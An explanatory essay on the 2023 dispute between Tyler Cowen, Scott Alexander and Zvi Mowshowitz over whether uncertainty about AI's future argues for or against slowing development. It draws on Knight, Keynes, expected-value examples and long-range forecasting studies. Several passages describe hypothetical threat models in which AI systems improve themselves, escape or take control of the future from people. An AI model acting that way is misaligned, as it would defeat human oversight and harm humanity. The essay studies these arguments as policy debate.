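# The radical uncertainty argument against slowing AI to avoid existential risk

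## The 2023 dispute and the terms it uses

The radical uncertainty argument holds that nobody can foresee where artificial intelligence (AI) will lead, so predictions of catastrophe give no good reason to slow its development. The economist Tyler Cowen made the best-known version of the argument in March 2023. His critics accepted some of its premise but rejected its conclusion, while campaigners for a pause in AI training used nearly the same premise to argue for slowing down. The dispute is therefore fairly narrow. If nobody knows where AI will lead, is that a reason to slow down, a reason not to, or neither?

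### The exchange

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released its model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The announcement, *GPT-4*, reported that the model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the previous model had scored around the bottom 10%. The programmer Willison (2023) quoted the announcement on his blog the same day.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, then published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute argued, in part, that nobody, including the makers, could understand, predict or reliably control the new systems. In the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, Akhil (2023) more plainly tied this unpredictability to the case for a pause, arguing that no single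 company can forecast what extremely powerful AI would mean for society, and that society needs time to adapt.

The letter is dated 22 March, but most readers first saw it a week later. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute had put it under embargo, and people shared it on social media too soon. Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) appeared on 29 March, when the letter had a little over 1,000 signatures. Cowen's Marginal Revolution post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), came out between those two dates, on 27 March, and doesn't mention the letter. Cowen asks in general terms whether to "halt or slow down", and argues that radical agnosticism is the right response to predictions of doom and that society should go ahead with AI.

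Cowen is a professor of economics at George Mason University, director of the Mercatus Center (a free-market think tank), and co-founder of the blog Marginal Revolution, according to The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes a long-running newsletter that was mostly about AI by 2023.

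Cowen's doubts predate GPT-4. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI [color him skeptical]* (2023) excerpts a December 2022 talk at the University of St Andrews in which he discussed effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He treated the way fear of AI had become linked with the fight against malaria in that movement as a historical and sociological puzzle.

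The economist Smith (2023) replied on 28 March, calling the post very good but disagreeing strongly with one of its premises, that recent decades had lacked radical technological change. By 30 March another blog, Further or Alternatively's *AI risks* (2023), was pointing readers to a very long rebuttal by Mowshowitz, a shorter one by Alexander, and Cowen's answer to Alexander. The dispute's catchphrase comes from the title of Alexander's piece, Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, which accused Cowen of inferring that things will be fine from the premise that nothing can be predicted. Mowshowitz argued that one needs no detailed forecast to expect trouble from machines much more intelligent than people.

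After the letter came out, the argument about prediction became mixed with an argument about policy. Cowen opposed the pause and passed on so many objections to it that Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (thezvi), called him the de facto leader of the opposition. In the first week of May, The Free Press reprinted Cowen's essay almost unchanged, adding an explanation of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human ability in every area). The editor noted in her introduction that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google that week and was warning against scaling the technology up further. She summarized the essay as arguing that nobody can or will stop AI. Cowen does argue this, but it is a separate claim from the one about prediction.

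By 15 May 2023, Cowen's emphasis had moved again. In EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he argued that the worriers owed the public a more convincing case and were too willing to give the state power to deal with a danger that was far from certain. He has stayed hopeful about the technology, though in *AI Will Change What It Is to Be Human. Are We Ready?*, Cowen and Balwit (2025) foresee both an age of flourishing and a crisis over what it is to be a person.

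The three writers in this dispute all favour economic growth and distrust most regulation. Mowshowitz grants that the standard complaint that regulators stifle innovation and miss their aims is usually accurate, but he thinks AI may be a case where stifling innovation is the right response. Alexander makes the same point as a joke, writing that American society excels at strangling innovation and has at last met a problem that suits its talents. Since the three would agree about almost any other invention, their disagreement has to come from something about AI, or from how each of them reasons when he cannot predict the outcome.

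### Existential risk, alignment and credence

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. This includes a world in which people survive under machines they can never again overrule. It excludes a depression or a war, however terrible, because survivors can rebuild and learn from it, which nobody can do after an existential catastrophe.

Writers often use the term "existential risk" loosely. In one post, Alexander gives 33% first as his chance of existential risk from AI and later as his chance that AI causes human extinction, although existential risk is the wider category. The open letter groups the risk of losing control of civilisation with the prospect of machines flooding the world with propaganda and taking over jobs. Mowshowitz complained that these worries call for very different responses, though he suspected the institute had merged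 them on purpose, since a pause in training would help with all of them. Only losing control of civilisation is an existential risk, and it is the worry that Cowen's post addresses.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what their makers and users intend. OpenAI said in its announcement that it had spent six months aligning GPT-4, by which it meant getting the model to state facts more accurately, follow directions and refuse certain requests. People who worry about existential risk have in mind the harder task of aligning a system more capable than its makers, which they could not correct if it turned out to have the wrong goals. Cowen supports alignment work and has funded some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant programme. He objects to slowing AI development, or at least to slowing it based on a forecast.

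A credence is how strongly someone believes a claim, stated as a probability. It can be read as a betting price, so someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 33% should think 33 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Alexander's 33% can be read the same way, although such a bet would be hard to collect on. He contrasts his figure with the median AI researcher's, which he takes from a survey to be 5–10%. Cowen gives no figure. He calls existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", and Alexander complains that this phrase could mean 1% or 33%, which would justify quite different policies.

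A credence does not indicate how much evidence lies behind it. A person may have a credence of 50% that a coin will land heads and also 50% that the taller of two unknown tennis players will win their match. The first credence is based on a great deal of experience with coins, but the second is based on almost nothing, so a single remark from somebody who has seen the players could move it to 90%. Economists have argued for a century about whether this difference should affect what people do.

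### Knight and Keynes on not knowing

The American economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). In a situation of risk, nobody knows which outcome will occur, but the probabilities are known, either from symmetry, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. Knight's own example was a champagne maker who cannot tell which bottles will burst but knows roughly what share will, and so can enter the breakages in his accounts as a fixed cost. In a situation of uncertainty, the case is too unlike any other for such a record to exist. Someone deciding whether to leave a steady job for a firm that a friend founded last month can form an opinion of the firm's chances, but she has no class of past cases to estimate them from. Knight thought that competition turns ordinary risk into an insurable cost, so business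 profit comes from uncertainty, which can also ruin entrepreneurs.

In Knight's terms, existential risk from AI is a case of uncertainty rather than risk, because nobody has a record of civilisations that built machines cleverer than themselves.

John Maynard Keynes returned to the subject in a 1937 article defending his *General Theory*. He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. His examples of real uncertainty include the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention. He saw no scientific basis for calculating probabilities on such matters and wrote, "We simply do not know." Two features of the passage bear on the later dispute. Keynes treats uncertainty as a matter of degree, whereas Knight's terms suggest a sharp line. He also did not think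 that ignorance excuses anyone from choosing, and he observed that the need to act makes practical people behave as if they had properly calculated the advantages and disadvantages. He did not use "uncertain" to mean unlikely, and the European war he gave as an example began two and a half years later.

Radical uncertainty, the phrase Cowen uses, means not knowing the possible outcomes, or their probabilities, well enough to calculate with them. A person may be able to list the possible outcomes but have no idea how likely each one is, or may be unable even to list them. Both kinds of uncertainty apply to AI to some degree, though existential catastrophe is an outcome people have identified.

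Another tradition denies that probabilities are ever unavailable in this way. In a 1926 essay, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring a person's beliefs by the bets they would accept. On that view, anyone who has to choose can reveal a credence through their choices, whatever the evidence. Alexander argues similarly that a person who can prove nothing either way still has to make a best guess. Much of his exchange with Cowen is about whether such a guess is information or, as Cowen suspects, an illusion of predictability.

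### What a calculation needs

The ordinary method for choosing under risk is to compare expected values. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a market trader can put her stall outdoors or in a covered hall. Outdoors she makes £200 on a dry day and loses £100 on a wet one. In the hall she makes £80 in any weather. The forecast gives a 30% chance of rain.

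- Outdoors: 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × (−100) = 140 − 30 = £110
- In the hall: £80

On average she does better outdoors. Without the forecast, the chance of rain is an unknown *p*, and the value of going outdoors is 200 − 300*p*. That could be anything between £200 and −£100, so she can't tell whether it is more than £80.

The two options are equal when *p* is 40%, so she only needs to know whether the chance of rain is above or below 40%. If she can say only that it is between 10% and 30%, a range philosophers call an imprecise credence, the outdoor stall is worth between £110 and £170 and is the better choice throughout that range. If she can say only that it is between 10% and 60%, the stall is worth between £20 and £170, and expected value alone no longer settles the choice. How much a missing probability matters therefore depends on the stakes as well as on how little she knows. The choice is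 harder with AI because people also disagree about how to value the outcomes, and the survival of the species has no market price.

### Going ahead, slowing down and stopping

The trader had two options. The debate about AI has at least three, and the people in it often merge two of them.

Going ahead means letting companies develop AI at whatever pace they choose. It is compatible with work on alignment, and Cowen wants both. Slowing down means delaying some of the work temporarily or until conditions are met. The open letter proposed this kind of delay. It covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which concerned a handful of companies, and left other research and existing products alone. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the letter, expected the six months to have very little effect on the pace of progress, because labs could go on gathering data and refining the models they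 had. He valued the pause as practice in coordination. Stopping means ending the most advanced work with no date for resuming it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whom Cowen names as an extreme pessimist, declined to sign the letter because he thought six months was far too short, and he called for much more in *Time* magazine. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute itself moved in this direction, with a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

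Some invented figures show why the options need separate treatment. Suppose a good outcome from AI is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and never building advanced AI is worth 0. Going ahead carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. Slowing down reduces the benefits by 5 and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead | 0.90 × 100 − 0.10 × 1,000 | −10 |
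| Slowing down | 0.92 × 95 − 0.08 × 1,000 | 7.4 |
| Stopping | no gain, no catastrophe | 0 |

Here slowing down is best and going ahead is worst. But suppose that slowing down lets a less careful country take the lead, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 11%. The value of slowing down then drops to about −25, below going ahead, while stopping is still worth 0 if it could be made to hold everywhere. The ranking changes even though the chance of catastrophe from going ahead is 10% in both cases, because slowing down now has a different effect on the risk. That effect is a second unknown, and a person could know very little about it while having a firm credence about the risk of going ahead. Cowen would also dispute the 0, since he denies that a world without advanced AI would stay as it is.

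Both sides blurred these lines in 2023. Cowen's post treats halting and slowing as one proposal, and Mowshowitz objected that Cowen's later response to the letter equated any temporary pause with a permanent one. The letter's wording was partly responsible, because it stated that labs should develop powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive. Mowshowitz thought this standard was close to a ban, since hardly any new technology with wide effects could meet it. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, the researcher Aschenbrenner described two loud camps, one for shutting everything down and one for just going for it, and found both untenable. He wanted an alignment effort modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines. That proposal is compatible with either going ahead with AI or slowing it down.

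## Cowen's argument, step by step

Cowen's Marginal Revolution post is an informal essay, and he doesn't number or sort his premises. Some concern what anyone can know about the future of AI, and the rest concern what would happen if America held back. Alexander criticized the claims about knowledge, and Cowen complained that he had missed the practical ones, so it matters which claims support the conclusion.

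### The seven steps

Cowen starts from the view that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble, in which American power kept them physically safe and no truly radical technological change took place. He thinks AI is now ending the technological calm, and that the political calm may end too, depending on what happens with Ukraine and Taiwan. From there he argues roughly as follows.

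1. Nobody can foresee where a radical technology will lead. "No one is good at predicting the longer-term or even medium-term outcomes", Cowen writes, citing fire and the printing press.
2. Any particular future is therefore improbable, and this includes human extinction. The right attitude is an agnosticism on which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely".
3. Destruction is easier to describe than a flourishing world, so long discussion breeds gloom: "the longer you talk about it, the more pessimistic you will become".
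4. The period of stability will end whatever anyone does about AI, so "there is no 'ongoing stasis' option on the table".
5. AI offers immense benefits, and it can "help us deal with other existential risks".
6. Slowing down would hand the lead to China, and no international agreement is available to prevent that. Cowen asks why Americans should wait for "a 'more Chinese' version of the alignment problem".
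7. A confident civilisation welcomes more intelligence. Cowen wonders what sort of civilisation "turns away from the challenge".

He concludes, "So we should take the plunge."

Step 1 doesn't apply to the short run, which Cowen allows that people can predict, if imperfectly. He doesn't say where the short run ends.

Step 3 is a claim about a bias in human reasoning that would hold for other technologies as well as AI. A story about how humanity dies needs only one event, while a story about how it thrives has to explain how work, government and family life would fit together, which is very hard to do for a world nobody has seen. The gloomy story is therefore more complete, and people take its completeness as a sign that it is likely. Cowen thinks a person's "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" has to step in at some point. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no single mind can gather the knowledge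 scattered through a society, and the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends on discoveries not yet made.

### What the claims about knowledge leave open

Even if steps 1 to 3 are all true, they don't show that society should go ahead, because none of them compares going ahead with slowing down. The open letter drew the opposite conclusion from much the same premise as step 1, so each side must also rely on some other premise.

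A simple inequality shows what is missing. Let *D* be the expected harm that slowing down would prevent, *B* the benefits that it would delay or lose, and *C* the harm that it would cause by letting a less careful rival take the lead. Going ahead is the better choice when

*B* + *C* > *D*

Steps 1 to 3 mainly bear on *D*. If they are right, nobody can estimate *D* well, each particular story that contributes to it is improbable, and people who have argued about it for years probably overestimate it. But even if all of that is true and extinction is unlikely, *D* could still be larger than *B* and *C* together, because it is a reduction in probability multiplied by an enormous loss. If slowing down cut the chance that everyone dies by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about eight million lives in expectation, counting only people alive today.

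Step 3 also supports less than it first appears to. If long discussion makes people too pessimistic, they should discount the conclusions they reached that way and return to what they believed before, but step 3 doesn't establish what they should have believed then. Mowshowitz accepted that destroying is easier than creating, but he said he almost never heard anyone base the case for worry on that. He thought creation had usually outpaced destruction in the past because intelligent people were working towards the things people value, and he expected this to change once machines had more control over what happens.

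### What the practical claims add

Step 4 changes what Cowen is comparing AI with. An obvious objection to his argument is that nobody would board an aeroplane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that the uncertainty is coming anyway. If he is right, slowing down would not lead to a safe and familiar world, so uncertainty about going ahead is not by itself a reason for delay. This doesn't show that the two options are equally dangerous, because one uncertain future may be much worse than another.

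Aschenbrenner objected that the choice between "ongoing stasis" and "take the plunge" leaves out most of what people could do. He agreed with Cowen that the uncertainty was tremendous, that no specific scenario deserved much weight, that the good would probably outweigh the bad and that America had to stay ahead of China. But he put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at about 5% over the next twenty years, which he found alarming. Someone can therefore accept most of Cowen's premises and still think that "take the plunge" leaves the main policy question unanswered.

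Step 5 concerns *B*. Cowen expects gains from making intelligence cheap and widely available, including AI's possible help against other existential risks. If that help is real, a delay meant to reduce existential risk would also add to it, because humanity would face those other risks for longer without AI's help.

Step 6 raises *C*, because Cowen thinks a Chinese lead would be bad in itself, and lowers *D*, because an American delay prevents little harm if somebody else builds the same system a year later. This double effect makes it the strongest of the practical steps. Even someone who was convinced that AI was very dangerous, and who rejected all of steps 1 to 3, could still go ahead because they thought waiting would make the danger worse.

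Step 7 is partly an appeal to character and partly a prediction. Mowshowitz answered the appeal in kind, saying that a civilisation might turn away because it wanted to survive. The prediction is tentative. Cowen wonders whether societies without this sort of self-confidence might perish "with or without AI". If they would, slowing down would also harm the society that chooses it. His post gives no example of a society that perished in this way.

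Steps 4 to 7 supply the comparison that steps 1 to 3 lack, but Alexander's reply in Astral Codex Ten left them out. The passages he quotes run from the difficulty of prediction to the remark that AI risk "should not impress you very much", then skip to "So we should take the plunge". All of Cowen's discussion of stability, benefits, China and civilisation comes between those two sentences. Without it, Cowen seems to draw his conclusion from uncertainty alone.

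In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), Cowen called Alexander's piece "a gross misrepresentation". He wrote that Alexander had ignored his critical point that all this was happening anyway, as well as the argument about China, Knightian uncertainty and the whole idea of historical reasoning. Cowen was right about the omission, but one item on his list, that people cannot make AI safer until they have seen more of the progress, isn't in his original post either. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 270*, Alexander then responded, and the two disagreed partly about whether Alexander had misunderstood Cowen's post.

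### An agnostic's forecasts

Steps 5 and 6 supply the missing comparison, but they are forecasts. Claiming that AI will bring immense benefits, or will help against other existential risks, means predicting the medium- or long-run results of a radical technology, and according to step 1 no one is good at this. Step 6 is a prediction about how diplomacy will go and what sort of system a Chinese lead would produce. Near the start of the post, Cowen also predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, though he later recommends agnosticism.

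Cowen also made forecasts elsewhere. In his answer to Alexander, he judged that the Chips Act, a 2022 American law subsidising domestic chip-making, was unlikely to change China's "medium-term trajectory". The medium term is one of the two horizons that step 1 rules out. *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?* quotes him from February 2022 as saying that rogue AI made his head hurt because the topic was so complicated, and that nuclear war was "the much greater large-scale risk, by far". Ranking nuclear war so far above rogue AI requires some estimate of both risks.

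This inconsistency is common and doesn't prove any of the seven steps false, but a reader can't accept all of them as they stand. A commenter on *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, an essay on how people who distrust probabilities and people who rely on them might talk about AI, offered a fair test. Someone who calls one subject unpredictable but makes confident predictions about others that look just as unpredictable is probably relying on intuition rather than following a principle.

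Cowen could try to pass this test by using his exemption for the short run. People were already using ChatGPT at work by March 2023, so predicting that cheap machine intelligence would be useful the following year was a modest forecast. Parts of step 6, such as the observation that American companies were leading at the time, are hardly forecasts. But the exemption doesn't cover AI's help against other existential risks, or the claim that a Chinese lead would leave the world worse off in the end. The worriers could also use the exemption, since anyone who expects dangerous systems within a few years is making a short-run forecast.

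Cowen would do better to distinguish general patterns from particular events. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek held that people who study complex systems can often predict the general pattern of what will happen, though not the details. Cowen could likewise say that he has no idea what AI will do, but that new technologies have usually made people better off. This fits his demand for historical reasoning, but it also allows his opponents to use generalisations. Mowshowitz says that his worry depends on the generalisation that much more capable beings end up in control of less capable ones, not on any detailed story. Aschenbrenner adds that history includes *Homo sapiens* wiping out the Neanderthals. The two sides would then have to argue about which generalisation covers AI, which Cowen had hoped to avoid.

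He might instead offer steps 5 and 6 only to people who trust forecasts, arguing that if they insist on adding up possible futures, they should include the cures and the Chinese systems. An agnostic can say this without contradiction, but he can't then use the result to justify his own decision to go ahead, since he doesn't believe in such sums.

Cowen therefore has to choose how strict step 1 is. A strict version rules out the forecasts of doom, but also most of steps 5 and 6. If he loosens it to keep those steps, forecasts of doom have to be judged on their merits too. Step 4 has less of this problem because Cowen bases it largely on what people could already see in 2023: several institutions had working models, the models were popular and cheap to run, and officials in Washington showed little alarm. But concluding from these facts that nobody could slow the technology down still requires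 a prediction.

### Three readings of the conclusion

Readers disagree about what Cowen infers from the uncertainty, and his wording supports a weak, a middle and a strong reading.

On the weak reading, Cowen claims only that forecasts of doom are too unreliable to drive policy. He declines to argue with the forecasters on their "chosen terms", and he warns that people who keep arguing talk themselves into "an illusion of predictability". A government that accepted this reading could still slow AI down for other reasons, such as harm that existing systems were already causing. *Wizards and prophets of AI* seems to take Cowen this way. It lists opinions ranging from Yudkowsky's certainty of doom to a probability under 2%, which it attributes to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and reports Cowen's view as "we just can't know".

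On the middle reading, uncertainty gives no reason to slow down. This goes further by also rejecting the argument, made with the aeroplane comparison, that ignorance itself calls for caution. It depends on step 4, and it needs steps 5 and 6 to get from "no reason to slow down" to "go ahead". Another commenter under *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* gave a sympathetic version. He took Cowen to be saying that civilisation depends on an optimistic attitude to Knightian uncertainty and on letting people act on their own judgement, and that society should keep doing what has worked. This version makes the argument a rule of conduct, which can be sensible even if nobody can predict the outcome of a particular case. Its defender still needs some reason to think AI is the kind of case in which the rule has worked.

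On the strong reading, humanity will probably be fine. Alexander read the post this way, and his charge of fallacy applies to this version. Cowen replied that the restatement was "simply not what I wrote", and he has a point, since he never writes that things will be fine and he expects a large absolute quantity of bad disruption. But he moves from the claim that nobody can foresee the future to the claim that existential risk is a "distant possibility". That is a low estimate, and he supports it only by saying that every other imagined future is distant too. The headline of a post on The Book Haven quotes a later remark by Cowen, that he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world, but this is consistent with all three readings.

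The middle reading fits the post best, because it gives the practical steps a role in the argument. Cowen also seems to believe the strong conclusion, but he states it early on as his own view and doesn't derive it from the seven steps.

Cowen's support for alignment research is compatible with all three readings. He presents it as a concession made despite his agnosticism, but it is smaller than it sounds. He wants people to work on alignment "just as we do with all other technologies, to improve them". This puts it in the same class as better brakes for cars, whereas people who worry about extinction think it decides whether anyone survives. Still, he has funded some of this research, which would make little sense unless he expected current work to improve later systems. So on this subject he is willing to act on a guess about the medium run.

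### Mowshowitz's five disagreements

Mowshowitz went through the post paragraph by paragraph, including the practical steps that Alexander had skipped, and finished with a list of five disagreements about steps 1, 2, 4 and 6.

| Mowshowitz's position | Cowen's step |
|---|---|
| Particular scenarios of rapid, complete catastrophe are much more likely than Cowen allows | 2 |
| Most of the other futures with sufficiently powerful AI are existentially bad too | 2 |
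| People can make useful predictions beyond the short run | 1 |
| The outcome is not yet fixed, and neither slowing down nor a deal with China is hopeless | 4 and 6 |
| Recent decades already brought great disruption, and the end of American dominance would be less dangerous than Cowen suggests | 4 |

The two objections to step 2 are easy to confuse. Mowshowitz thinks some specific disasters are likely, such as an AI system improving itself and taking control before anyone notices a struggle, but he says he isn't relying on them. He worries mainly because, once machines more intelligent than people are directing events, most possible outcomes are bad for people, and the good ones require something specific to go right. If he is right, step 2 can be true without being reassuring. Even if a hundred scenarios each have a probability of 1%, extinction could be the result in one of them or in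 sixty.

The disagreement about prediction affects how much the other disagreements matter. Mowshowitz traces Cowen's view to *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen's earlier book in defence of economic growth. As Mowshowitz reads him, Cowen thinks nobody can say anything useful about the distant future, so the technical details of AI don't matter. Mowshowitz answers that the details would matter even to someone who dismissed every specific scenario, because they help show whether the remaining futures are mostly good or mostly bad.

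He concedes much of step 4. He agrees that lasting stasis is impossible, and he had no hope of preventing GPT-5. He also allows that a race may be unavoidable, in which case it might be right to go ahead reluctantly. But he thinks that Cowen's fatalism would make the race faster and less safe, and that the need to beat China, even if real, is not evidence about how dangerous going ahead would be. He thinks a person who goes ahead because the alternatives are worse should still want to know whether the chance of disaster is 5% or 90%.

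The list leaves out step 5, on which Cowen and Mowshowitz nearly agree. Mowshowitz expected great things from systems like GPT-4 and thought that, apart from the risk of what would come after them, their direct risks were fully acceptable.

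## How well the effects of new technologies can be predicted

Cowen supports step 1, the claim that nobody can foresee where a radical technology will lead, with the historical examples of fire, the printing press and fossil fuels. He cites no research on forecasting, but psychologists have scored the accuracy of some long-range predictions. Those about subjects that change slowly were more accurate than step 1 would suggest.

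### Fire, print and coal

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Mainz by the early 1450s. Cowen credits the press with enabling the scientific and industrial revolutions, and also connects it with the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. No one in Mainz could have predicted any of that. Mowshowitz guesses that people in 1440 could have made very good predictions "in broad strokes", and that many people did, but he doesn't name any of them.

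At least one official partly foresaw the effects of printing. In the mid-1480s the archbishop of Mainz, Berthold von Henneberg, banned the printing of German translations without official approval, because he feared how ordinary readers would interpret religious texts. Some thirty years later, printed pamphlets in German spread Martin Luther's protest against the Church across the country. The archbishop had anticipated the general direction of change, though not Luther. But he had also had three decades to watch printers at work, so this was hardly a forecast made when the technology was new. In the 1490s the abbot Johannes Trithemius was still urging monks to copy books by hand, partly because he expected parchment to outlast printed paper.

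Cowen, writing more than five centuries after the printing press was invented, thinks anyone replaying world history would take it "in a heartbeat". A German during the Thirty Years' War in the 1630s might have disagreed, so whether a prediction of good or harm has come true depends partly on when someone checks it.

Fire is a poorer test of step 1. Early humans used it before *Homo sapiens* existed, and they left no predictions we can check. They must have learned quickly that it warmed, cooked and burned, but they could not have foreseen the steam engine, since they had no metal and no idea of a machine. Their failure to foresee it is weak evidence about how well people with physics and written history can predict the effects of a new technology.

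Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks a good prediction about fire was possible, namely that humans would harness more and more of nature, multiply, dominate the Earth and increasingly destroy what other animals value. He compares this with the Greek myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods and gave it to humanity. In the version Mowshowitz learned, the gods had forbidden the gift because it would let humans keep improving their abilities and eventually displace the gods, as the gods had displaced the Titans. He takes the myth as a sign that the ancients found the prediction reasonable.

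The Prometheus myth can't show that anybody made the prediction in advance. The Greeks told it after people had been farming and smelting metal for thousands of years, so they already knew what fire had made possible. In Hesiod's version, one of the oldest that survives, Zeus withholds fire to punish a trick over a sacrifice, not out of fear of being displaced. The comparison with fire is more useful for considering who benefits from a technology. Cowen calls fire good on net, and he is surely right for the species that controlled it. Many other large animals fared badly under human dominance, and Mowshowitz worries that AI will put humans in their position.

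In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C, about twice today's central estimate. He was right about the direction, but he expected the doubling to take around 3,000 years and thought the milder climate would be welcome. He made the calculation more than a century after steam engines began to spread the use of coal, so Cowen can still say that no one foresaw the effect of fossil fuels on the climate at the start.

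### Predicting details and predicting a direction

Arrhenius predicted a direction and got the details wrong. Forecasting details means naming particular events, usually with dates, while forecasting a direction means saying only which way something will move or who will prevail. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, give the example of structural engineers, who cannot predict exactly when a house will slide down a hill but can use the steepness of the slope, the depth of the foundations, the soil and the storms to estimate how fast the risk rises.

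Step 1 is very plausible when applied to details. If the case for AI catastrophe depended on a particular sequence of events, such as a certain company's system escaping in a certain year, Cowen would be right to give it little weight. But Mowshowitz's case depends on two claims about direction. The first is that systems that have goals, can copy themselves, and are faster and more intelligent than people will end up controlling the future. He thinks people will certainly give them goals, since programmers in early 2023 were already building tools to turn GPT models into agents, programs that pursue an aim over many steps. The second is that most outcomes would then be bad for humans.

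A sceptic could accept this distinction but doubt that direction can be predicted, because forecasts of direction have failed too. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that overpopulation would cause hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s. Famines killed far fewer, as harvests grew faster than the population. Yet demographers of the period forecast the population itself well. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* lists a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, and the real figure was about 6.1 billion. The size of the population was easier to predict than its effects, and step 1 is about effects.

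The sceptic can also question Mowshowitz's generalisation that the more capable take over from the less capable. Most of the evidence for it comes from animals and human societies, whose members evolved to compete for food and territory. Developers at least partly control how AI systems are trained, and nobody knows whether these systems will compete in the same way. Mowshowitz would reply that any ambitious goal gives a system a reason to gain control, however it acquired the goal. This disagreement is about mechanism. The engineers can forecast landslides because they understand soil, and Arrhenius could predict warming because he understood how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. Ehrlich also had a mechanism in mind, but he left out the improvement in crops. The argument about AI began before anybody had built the systems in question, so either side may have left out something just as important.

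### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Old predictions are hard to grade. Open Philanthropy found that many were too vague to call true or false, and that even a precise one may depend on figures that nobody kept collecting. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for testing the forecasts of political experts, avoided these problems by asking for probabilities on precise questions and waiting to see what happened.

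In 1988 he asked 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he put similar questions to 34 people, 11 of them nuclear specialists, and added 40 questions about borders and secession. By 2022 he could score all the answers. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear cases and 23% of the border cases had changed.

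He and his co-authors used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

| | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Average Brier score, borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |
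| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong, nuclear weapons | 23% | 45% |
| Forecasts above 50% that proved wrong, borders | 24% | 27% |

The nuclear specialists beat a rule that always predicted change at its true frequency, which no one could have known beforehand. One wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea followed in 2006. Specialists in borders did no better than anyone else. Errors on borders also grew two and a half times as fast with the length of the forecast as errors on nuclear weapons did. Tetlock and colleagues project that border forecasts would be no more accurate than a coin toss after a little more than fifty years.

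These results narrowly contradict the view that all long-range forecasting is hopeless. Tetlock and his co-authors concede that their samples were small, that they deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, and that forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They also didn't test Cowen's narrower claim, which is about radical new technologies. By 1988 the atomic bomb was 43 years old and its physics was in textbooks, so a comparable test of step 1 would need forecasts from 1945 of what the bomb would do to the world.

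The study also shows that a good score for forecasting a rare disaster can be weak evidence of good judgment. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 11% that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, while the others gave 18%. The specialists scored better because nobody used one. But even if the true risk had been 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without nuclear use would have been 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so the outcome can't settle which group judged the danger correctly.

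### The 2022 tournament

The best-known attempt to forecast existential risk is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Its 169 participants were experts on particular threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-run predictions. They made individual forecasts, then discussed them in teams and revised them. Because nobody could be rewarded after an extinction for having predicted it, the organisers rewarded people on the long-run questions for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

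According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, with a median estimate for extinction of 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. In another survey, the superforecasters' estimate was 0.225%, and it rose only to 1% when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070. They doubted both that powerful AI would come soon and that it would be deadly. In a follow-up with 22 people chosen for their disagreement, the Forecasting Research Institute found a still wider gap, with the worried group giving existential catastrophe from AI a 20% chance by 2100 and the sceptics giving it 0.12%.

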